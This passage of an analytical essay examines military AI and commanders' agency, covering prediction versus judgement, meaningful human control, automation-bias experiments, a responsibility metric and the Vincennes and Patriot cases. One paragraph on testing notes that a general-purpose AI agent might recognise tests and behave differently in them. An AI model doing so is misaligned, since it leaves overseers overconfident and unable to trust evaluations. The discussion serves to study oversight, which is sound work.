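The targeting software from the artillery example could increase one commander's agency and reduce another's, depending on how their brigades are run. Suppose two brigades buy it. The northern brigade keeps six analysts with their own drones and lets its commander hold any strike without explaining herself. She can now look into places she never had time to check, and she can still refuse the strikes the software proposes there. The southern brigade dismisses its analysts and promotes the commanders who destroy the most launchers, and its commander approves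 whatever the software lists.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give a reason to expect armies to need more human judgement as their software improves. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes labelling a lorry in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgement means working out how much each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and when one thing becomes easier to get, whatever people use with it, such as judgement, tends to become more valuable. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

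In an example with invented numbers, half the lorries in a wood are rocket launchers and half carry farm goods. The commander loses 10 points for hitting a farm lorry. Hitting a launcher gains her 8 points in half of cases and loses her 12 in the other half, because of the harm the strike would do nearby. She can tell these two kinds of case apart only by thinking carefully about what she values. She scores 0 for holding fire. The table shows her average score per lorry if she always takes the best option available to her.

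| | Without judgement | With judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Without prediction** | 0 | 0 |
| **With prediction** | 0 | 2 |

Without software to identify the launchers, even a strike she has thought through loses 1 point on average. With the software but no careful thought, hitting a launcher loses 2 points on average. She holds fire in either case. She strikes only when she has both the software and time to think carefully, hitting the quarter of lorries that are worth 8 points each. The software therefore raises the value of her judgement from zero to 2 points per lorry.

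This depends on how much effort judgement takes. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, finds that prediction and judgement increase each other's value only if judgement is not too difficult. In the example, careful thought gains 4 points per launcher, so she won't bother if the staff time it takes is worth more than that.

The value of the commander's judgement also depends on whether the army counts the harm nearby. If it ignores that harm, every launcher is worth 8 points, so she fires at all of them and her judgement is again worth nothing. The 2022 article, in a passage reproduced on the website OODA Loop, calls the overall effect of cheaper prediction on decision-making "indeterminate". The economics shows when judgement is useful, but not whether an army will ask for it or whom it will ask.

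The division between prediction and judgement is also less clear in practice. According to an article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the line between machines that predict and humans who judge is likely to become increasingly blurred. The software's ranking of the lorry as fourth out of forty depends partly on a judgement about how much a launcher matters compared with a radar or a bridge, even though it looks like a prediction.

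### Stable tasks and shared standards

Good data and agreed aims are easier to find in business than in war, which Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* is because institutions supply them in business. A ride-hailing company can automate routing and billing because it has standardised maps and records of many earlier trips. In war, enemies hide and lie, and people on the same side may disagree about what they are fighting for.

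Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. They include plenty of past examples, clear feedback and a pattern that doesn't change quickly. Ordering tyres for a brigade's lorries meets all three. The army has years of records, learns within months whether it ordered too many, and can expect next year's lorries to wear out their tyres much as this year's did. Finding rocket launchers is much harder, because the enemy may move them into barns or build decoys, and the army may never find out what it hit. Lindsay notes the irony that if AI speeds up war, as forecast, the patterns it learned will go out of date sooner.

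His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable before its first use. Other military software became reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

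Lindsay's forecasts are less well supported than his explanation. He wrote that war at machine speed is always ten years away, and that fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible. But munitions in Ukraine have reportedly completed the last stage of an attack without human approval, and AI agents like those Nichols commands can already plan and carry out long tasks. Lindsay can explain the munitions, because following a tank across an open field is a narrow and fairly stable task. But his explanation doesn't show that such tasks will stay few.

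The argument is also bad news for citizens. If automation works best where institutions are strong and data are plentiful, it may work better for a government watching its own population than for an army fighting abroad. Lindsay expects AI to be especially useful for censorship, surveillance and internal security, above all in states with weak privacy protections and leaders who agree on what threatens them. Such a government might still need its officers' judgement at the front while needing fewer police and officials at home. Citizens would then lose political leverage, and would have less reason than commanders to be reassured by the institutional argument.

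### Technology firms inside headquarters

Armies that want these tools need people who can build and maintain them, and many of those people work for private companies. In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025), a professor of war studies, examines this relationship in the United States, Britain and Israel. He interviewed 126 people according to most accounts, or 123 according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*. He finds that armed forces use AI to process data for planning, targeting and cyber operations, and that it is not replacing commanders or combatants. To use AI this way, armed forces have brought civilian technologists into operational headquarters to work beside military staff. King calls the resulting alliance a "military-tech complex".

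King's evidence predates the American campaign against Iran in 2026, but Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) makes a similar claim about that war. It holds that AI changed how the people who chose targets used their judgement, but did not replace them.

A company that sells a tank can leave once the crew has learned to drive it, but targeting software needs new data and frequent changes, so its supplier has a reason to stay. If a colonel complains that the list of targets is too short, a company engineer can lower the confidence threshold overnight so that the software lists more of them. The commander who approves strikes the next morning had no part in that change, even though no machine has taken a decision away from anyone.

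King's findings therefore count against the claim that machines are taking power from people in general, but they fit the claim that some people are losing power to others. The clearest gains go to the companies that supply the technology. Freedman (2026), in a review also titled *AI, Automation, and War*, describes how military contracts helped start the digital revolution and how armed forces came to rely on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir. A company that an army relies on can refuse a government's request. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk declined to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Ukraine could not dismiss him as it could a general who refused to support an operation.

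Technology workers may gain leverage too. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes Maven, which began in 2017, as arguably the US military's most significant AI project. Other companies carried on with the work, so the protest did not stop it. Engineers have the kind of leverage that soldiers once had, but only if the government can't replace them.

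King maintains that when commanders defer to AI, that is also "a collective human choice". Alnajar, who reviewed the book, replies that choosing to defer is not the same as exercising meaningful oversight. They may both be right, because the officers who designed the procedure chose to let commanders defer, while a commander who joins the unit later and has a few seconds for each target may have no practical alternative. Jacobin's review argues that the procedure preserves just enough human control to deflect responsibility.

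### Agency spread between people and machines

The University of Exeter reports that Simona Soare, a panellist at the launch of King's book, suggested that AI might soon filter so much data that it would frame, or perhaps even determine, what a commander thinks. It would then be hard to say which part of a decision was the commander's own. Bode argues that agency in such cases is distributed, meaning that it arises from how people and machines work together and doesn't belong to either alone.

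Bode criticises military planners who divide work by listing what people do well and what machines do well. This assumes that those strengths stay the same after the work changes. If software takes over the search for launchers, the analyst has to watch for the software's rare mistakes instead. People are bad at staying alert for rare events, so the new arrangement has a weakness that neither the analyst nor the software had before.

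Bode places working practices on a spectrum according to how much room they leave for human or machine agency. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, similarly describe how increasing levels of autonomy in American military systems shape the way people take part in decisions. A brigade can move along Bode's spectrum without changing its software. For example, analysts have more room for their own judgement if they write down what they see in a picture before the software's label appears than if they see the label first.

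Some readers will object, as Robillard would, to attributing any agency to machines. They can still accept most of Bode's account if they read "agency" as "influence". Bode herself rejects the idea of a machine agency separate from the people who built the system. A more practical worry is that if agency is spread over a network of engineers, analysts, commanders and programs, each person can blame the rest of the network when something goes wrong.

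### What meaningful human control requires

The demand for meaningful human control is partly an attempt to prevent this. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential definition in 2018. Like Schwarz, they started from Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, and they proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing.

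A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those people have good reason to spare a clinic, the system has to behave differently when a clinic is nearby. It meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must be in a position to know what the system can do and what effects it might have, and to see that others may justifiably hold her responsible for them.

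Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A ship's gun that fires automatically could meet both if it attacked only incoming missiles and the captain who switched it on knew its limits.

The conditions also don't specify who must have control. The reasons could be a minister's, and the person who understands the system could be an engineer at its supplier. A dictator with ten technicians might satisfy both conditions, at least if the standard counts his reasons as relevant. The conditions therefore do more to ensure that some person controls a weapon than to protect the agency of soldiers or citizens.

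More practical proposals help fill this gap for weapon operators. Operators need enough time to decide, information that doesn't all come from the machine, training in how it fails, and authority to refuse. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states also limit where an autonomous weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target. Bode points to models of control that cover a system from research and testing to retirement.

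### A munition over a wood

Suppose the northern brigade uses loitering munitions to look for rocket launchers in and around a wood. Each munition films the ground, labels the vehicles in view, and can attack with or without human approval. If it recognises only the shapes of vehicles, it will attack a launcher even when the crew is standing beside it with their hands up. The munition then fails the tracking condition, because the brigade has a strong reason to spare people who surrender and the munition can't respond to that reason. The brigade could meet the condition by having a person watch the video and cancel such attacks.

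To meet the tracing condition, the commander has to know how often the munition makes mistakes. Suppose it mistakes one harmless lorry in a hundred for a launcher, and five harmless lorries an hour pass through each square kilometre. If she sends it over four square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter about ten of them, and the chance that it mislabels at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. Over twenty square kilometres for two hours, it will encounter about 200, and the chance rises to 87 per cent. Limits on area and duration therefore make a mistake by the same weapon unlikely rather than probable, and let her work out the risk before she accepts it.

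These limits matter most if the enemy jams the radio link, because nobody can then approve or cancel an attack. The commander could allow the munition to attack by itself only inside a small area that her analysts have just checked. Anywhere else, it would fly home or crash in an empty field.

While the link works, the scarcest resource is time. If forty launchers will drive away within ten minutes and each decision should take five minutes, one officer can consider two launchers, so the brigade needs twenty officers to consider them all. If it has only four, it can attack at most eight launchers, or it can cut each decision to one minute and consider all forty. The brigade, not the munition, determines which of these happens, by choosing how many officers to employ and how many launchers it is willing to let escape.

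The officers also need a second source of information, such as a drone that the targeting software doesn't control. For training, the brigade could copy airport security, where software sometimes inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether the screeners notice. Planting false targets in the same way would keep the officers alert and show the brigade how often they catch a mistake, but the brigade would have to ensure that no planted target could lead to a real attack.

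Authority to refuse is the hardest requirement to check, because officers can have it on paper but not in practice. The brigade could make refusal the default, so that the munition doesn't strike if nobody answers. Because of automation bias, this default would protect officers more than a right they have to assert under pressure. The brigade could also record refusals and make sure that the officers who refuse most aren't passed over for promotion without good reason.

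### Systems that overseers cannot understand

The commander's calculation assumes that she knows how often the munition makes mistakes. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues that keeping humans in the loop is a comforting distraction because of an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its overseers can understand before it acts. A munition that seems to target launchers might instead respond to any long vehicle with a raised load. Tests in which every such vehicle was a launcher would not reveal the difference, and the munition could later attack a fire engine with its ladder raised.

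*Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that commanders have never needed to understand how a weapon works inside. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk missile has to know its performance, its failure modes and the rules for using it, but not its guidance algorithm. The essay proposes building targeting systems from small parts, testing each one, publishing its error rates and requiring it to do better than the people who did the job before. One part might only flag out-of-date information about a target.

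This reply works well for parts with a narrow job. If engineers run 3,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The brigade could meet the tracing condition with such figures, even if nobody could explain every calculation behind them. But the figures hold only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will look for conditions that differ. Parnas made the same point about the missile shield, whose designers could not know in advance what the attacking missiles or their decoys would be like.

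Testing provides less assurance about a general-purpose AI agent. If the agent can recognise a test and behave differently in it, more tests of the same kind may only make its overseers overconfident. The essay warns against calling this deception, since the word may not describe anything real inside a model, but the danger to a commander is the same if she calls it an engineering failure. The essay also supports mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal structure to learn how it produces its results and might reveal problems that tests miss. Until it does, an army that wants to keep meaningful control has to refuse some systems, or give them only tasks where it can measure their failures and survive them.

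### Institutions under competition

A defender of the competition argument could accept all of these requirements and still doubt that armies will adopt them. The brigade needs twenty officers to review its targets, and a munition confined to four square kilometres will miss launchers outside that area. If a rival has neither the reviewers nor the limit, the brigade may cut its officers and widen the area. Its institutions would then result from competition and could not decide how much choice remained. Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise to keep up, which would weaken the rules further.

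Another weakness Lindsay describes can arise without enemy action, because defence contractors and the armed services have political and financial reasons to oversell AI and undervalue the human work it depends on. Parnas complained that the organisation in charge of the missile shield was so busy promoting it that it couldn't judge the research. An army that promotes AI in the same way might dismiss its analysts because it believes exaggerated claims about what AI can do.

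But competition can also reward an army for keeping its analysts. Lindsay expects enemies to feed false data to AI systems and to move the fighting into situations the software wasn't trained for. If the enemy discovers that the software ignores launchers covered with hay, both brigades will start missing them. The northern brigade has six analysts with their own drones who may notice. The southern brigade might take weeks to find out, and would then have to ask the supplier for help. Lindsay therefore thinks armies that use AI will rely more on people.

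The people armies rely on may not be the ones who approve strikes, however. An engineer who can repair the software in an afternoon might be indispensable and still have no say over whom it helps to kill. Competition also protects some requirements better than others. Independent analysts help to win battles, so armies have a reason to keep them. A rule requiring five minutes of thought before each strike may mostly benefit civilians in the area, and an army fighting for survival has less reason of its own to accept the delay. Such a rule is more likely to need a law or an agreement with the enemy, and governments have a mixed record of keeping either under pressure.

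## Experiments on whether people still decide when a machine advises

A rule that gives an officer five minutes to think before each strike protects her agency only if she uses the time to make up her own mind. To study whether people do this, psychologists and political scientists have let them answer a question, shown them a machine's advice and recorded whether they changed their answer. Most participants have been civilians or cadets in no danger, so the results are a better guide to general tendencies than to what a commander would do in war.

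### Who changes an answer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned which wing and tail shapes to look for, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

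People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. This figure understates how often they deferred to the adviser when it disagreed with them, because it includes rounds in which it agreed. If the adviser disagreed in half of the rounds, and nobody dropped an answer that it supported, people deferred in about 46 per cent of disagreements. The 23 per cent figure alone is also a poor measure of automation bias, since deferring to correct advice is not an error.

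Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in people's background in AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. However, the estimate for the top is based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to 0.9, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

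Less skilled participants were also more likely to change their answers after AI advice, which is reasonable because they had more to gain from it. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It reports that in easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

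Judging from the counts, these percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. A regression limited to rounds with wrong AI advice gives higher rates, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. By either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did.

Kahn and colleagues lean towards crediting the cadets' training, though they say they can't prove it. The regression only partly supports this explanation. It controlled for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, none of which predicted who would follow wrong advice. If the cadets' lessons about AI protected them, one would expect background in AI to have helped other people too.

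The cadets also differed from the public in ways unrelated to lessons about AI. Of the cadets invited, 45 per cent chose to take part, for a small amount of course credit. They took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become familiar. They also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve, so the cadets may just have tried harder.

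One result does suggest that the cadets were judging the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing tests. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A person who gives more weight to a better-tested adviser is still deciding, even when she follows its advice.

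People can also reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In Kahn and colleagues' account of the USS Vincennes, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high. It covers 516 trials by 236 cadets, or about 2.2 each, which is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that each would see. It therefore seems to include people who gave the right answer, received matching advice from the AI and had no reason to switch.

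The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no alert. The commander in the artillery example would make such an error if she overlooked a launcher that the software left off her list.

Cadets aren't serving officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. They cite survey research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which US military respondents trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how armies should use and oversee it. Such surveys measure attitudes, which may not predict how the same people would act with seven seconds left.

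### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the machine more often when they could not check the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 participants in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

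The robot's opinions were random. It told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, and the researchers reminded them that errors could kill children. When the robot disagreed, people still reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online, and their decisions about firing went against their first identification in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent of cases respectively.

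The robot's advice made participants much less accurate. In the laboratory, 72.1 per cent of their first answers were right, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their answers were right. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Whether this shows people giving up their judgement depends on what they believed about the robot. Online participants rated its ability at the task as 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own as 2.9. Suppose a participant knows she is right 65 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that she is right is 0.65 × 0.2 ÷ (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8), or about 32 per cent. Given her beliefs, she should defer to the robot, and her mistake is to assume, with no evidence, that it is good at the task.

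Other details suggest that participants were still using some judgment of their own. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident (about 66 out of 100) than those who reversed it (about 49). Participants were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies". The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time with a humanlike robot that used expressive gestures and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed text.

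Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was nothing like real targeting and that participants had no relevant expertise. Participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that its advice was worthless. This lack of feedback is realistic in one respect, because an officer under fire may never find out what a shell hit, but an army could tell its officers how often the software errs.

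### Advice on a moral choice

The argument about moral judgement concerns how people weigh lives, not whether they remember a symbol correctly. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested this with 62 US military cadets. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

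The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from saving all the civilians, with 6 million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with 4 million. Once each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths. Almost half the cadets changed their choice, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

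These cadets were easily swayed, but no more by the robot than by the person. People's openness to a machine's moral advice may therefore be part of a general openness to advice, which commanders have always had. With groups this small, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the person. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order. The second recommendation matched what most cadets had preferred at the start, which may be why it was so persuasive. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended where they began, and most of the rest ended more protective of civilians.

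Few cadets said they had simply obeyed. Several who were advised by a robot wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and others said they had changed their choice because fewer people would die. People aren't always good at reporting why they changed their minds, but a person could at least act on these reasons. Tossell and colleagues conclude that a system giving moral advice should present competing values together. A designer who shows only the total number of deaths could push many officers the same way without their noticing.

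### What people feel they control

Someone might make her own decision and still feel that the machine made it. Psychologists call the awareness of being the agent of one's own actions the sense of agency. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* (Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to measure it. For the explicit measure, people rate their sense of agency. The implicit measure uses intentional binding, an illusion in which an action and its result seem closer together in time than they are.

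In a typical test, a person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. If the real delay is 400 milliseconds, she might estimate 250 when she chose to press the key and 330 when somebody told her to. Researchers interpret the shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Some psychologists instead think people underestimate the delay because they believe one event caused the other, which would make the estimate a poor measure of agency specifically.

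*Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, a 2012 study, found that as automation increased, people's estimates of the delay grew step by step and they rated their own agency lower. This is good evidence that automation can reduce people's sense of control, but the participants did have less control, so the feeling was accurate.

Human orders have a similar effect. In *Only giving orders?*, participants estimated longer delays when they followed an order than when they chose freely, whether or not their action gave someone an electric shock. People who gave the orders also showed a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and acted for themselves. So the sense of agency a person loses by obeying doesn't necessarily pass to the person giving the order.

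Military experience might strengthen or weaken people's sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared junior cadets, senior cadets and privates who could give a "victim" painful shocks for money, either freely or under orders. The researchers concluded that working in a strict hierarchy may reduce the sense of agency in general, but that it was stronger in trained officers. The study compared different people at one time, so the officers' result may instead be because people with a stronger sense of agency were more likely to become officers.

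Adriana Salatino, Emilie Caspar and colleagues added AI to such a test in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025). Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others nearby. They worked with two AI systems whose moral behaviour differed, and this behaviour influenced the cadets' decisions. The implicit measure showed a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations, but the cadets said they felt less responsible when working with either AI.

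These results are compatible, because a person can be absorbed in a hard choice and still think she shares the blame. They are a problem for an army that relies on a sense of responsibility to make its officers careful. Neither measure shows whether the cadets could have chosen otherwise, because an operator might feel fully in control of a button that does nothing, or feel powerless when she could stop a strike by speaking up.

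### From analysing information to choosing actions

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined how people perform as automation takes on more of a task. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced people's workload, but left them less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017), Følstad, Engen and colleagues likewise conclude from this research that automation limited to gathering and analysing information usually helps with routine work without making failures worse.

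For the artillery brigade, this suggests letting software label the lorry while people decide which targets matter and which battery should fire. An officer who makes those choices every day would be better prepared when the software breaks down. But analysis is hard to separate from recommendation in practice, because a ranked list that looks like analysis also works as a recommendation. Most of the experiments also involved older, more predictable automation than today's AI, and they measured performance rather than agency.

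Følstad and colleagues think automation can also increase people's agency. They interviewed developers and users of systems for air traffic, public emergencies and crowd evacuation. One researcher on the air traffic project wanted to automate the smaller decisions so that controllers could focus on "larger, more critical, tactical, or strategical decisions". Defenders of delegation expect this benefit, but the researcher was describing a plan for a system under development, not a measured result. A participant from the evacuation project described a less attractive possibility, that a venue might save money by having each employee watch five times as many cameras.

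### Measuring a person's share

If a person almost always follows the machine, an engineer might ask how much she contributes to the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate this. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In their example of an autonomous weapon under human supervision, the person's share of causal responsibility is

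Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final outcome, such as a strike or no strike, and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the classification is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's share is 0 if the classification completely determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about it.

Suppose the software recommends a strike in half of all cases, and the commander departs from its advice 5 per cent of the time, whether or not it recommends a strike. Strikes then happen half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the advice still doesn't know whether the commander will follow it, and that uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. The commander's share is therefore about 0.29.

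| How often she departs from the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |

Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share is often low even when she performs major functions, so a policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading. Their calculation gives the same result for a human on the loop, because she can override the machine in both arrangements, which differ only in whether she must act or can stay passive. Real officers may find it much harder to interrupt a countdown than to withhold an approval.

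A larger problem is that random errors raise the score. A commander who rejects 5 per cent of recommendations because her scouts have found farm lorries scores 0.29. So does one who presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time because he is very tired, although only the first is exercising judgement. A commander who ignored the software and flipped a coin would score 1, the maximum. This happens because the model is built on the assumption that the system has no internal noise, so all the remaining uncertainty counts as the human's contribution.

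Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment shows how misleading this measure can be. Participants' final answers differed from the robot's in about 21 per cent of all rounds. If the robot identified half of the targets as enemies, and participants departed equally often from both kinds of advice, their share of responsibility would be about 0.75. By this measure, they would have kept most of the responsibility, even though they reversed most of their answers when the robot's random advice contradicted them.

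The score can also be too low. A commander who investigates every target herself and finds that the machine is always right scores 0, because she never departs from its advice. She would have refused a bad recommendation, but the formula uses only her actual decisions.

One could correct for random error by subtracting the uncertainty about a decision that remains when an observer knows both the machine's advice and the person's own evidence. The first commander's figure would stay at 0.29 because the scouts' reports explain all her rejections, while the tired commander's would fall to zero because the reports explain none of his mistakes. An army could do this calculation only if it recorded what its commanders knew when they decided.

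### Whether deference is inevitable

Holbrook and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that deference is inevitable, since people deferred to a worthless adviser in most disagreements even after a warning. But they did so when they were unsure and had no way to check the advice. The West Point cadets, who could check, followed only about one in twelve wrong recommendations. In the nine-country experiment, people who had identified more of the practice aircraft correctly changed their answers less often after AI advice. These results suggest that deference depends heavily on whether people can do the task themselves. An army can influence that through training and by giving its officers their own sources of information.

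The design of the display may also help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overreliance in a task about planning healthy meals. They may help less when participants have to remember a symbol, because someone who has forgotten it can't look it up, as a cook can look up ingredients, or recover it by thinking for longer.

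In the four advice experiments that collected an initial answer, participants gave that answer before they saw the machine's advice. A targeting system might lack this safeguard, and an analyst who sees the software's label first may defer more than these participants did.

Deference could be worse with military software because the software could be more accurate than the advice in these experiments, which was often wrong. A system that an army had tested and bought might be wrong once in a hundred cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has watched the software get 99 targets right has good reason to trust it on the hundredth and little practice at noticing its errors.

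## What happened when armed forces relied on automated targeting and defence

Armed forces have used software to find and track targets in combat for decades. Inquiries into some of the worst mistakes show what the people involved knew and how long they had to decide. Official investigators documented two air defence cases in detail. Most of the evidence on Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza and the United States' use of it against Iran comes from anonymous officers and officials.

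### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, tracking and missile control. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used.

Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found from the ship's data tapes that the aircraft had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors in the control room told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending and speeding up. One also reported a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, perhaps because his equipment was still set to receive signals from the airport and picked up a military aircraft there. Aegis recorded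 the altitude and the code, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was, so Kahn and colleagues overstate the system's role when they write that it correctly identified an airliner.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. His crew radioed warnings, and he let the aircraft come closer than the 20 miles at which he had first planned to shoot. So he had some latitude, but he was relying on false reports. The large screens in front of him showed where the aircraft was, but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, somebody had to read a smaller display more than once and compare the numbers.

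Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The crew had reason to expect an attack. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose captain lost his command for failing to defend his ship. New rules also encouraged captains to fire sooner.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and wrote in 1989 that he had judged it to be no threat. The two captains reached opposite conclusions about the airliner, which suggests that the technology didn't dictate the decision. But Carlson's ship wasn't in a gun battle, so he could think more calmly.

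### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air defence system trusted it when it was wrong. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the crew thought they were under attack.

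The crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew couldn't easily check with anyone else. The board described them as fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats rather than the ones they would meet in Iraq, and hadn't taught them to recognise false alarms.

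On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile and received an order to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In Scharre's account, nobody decided to fire at the F/A-18, whereas the crew in Kuwait had accepted the software's mistake.

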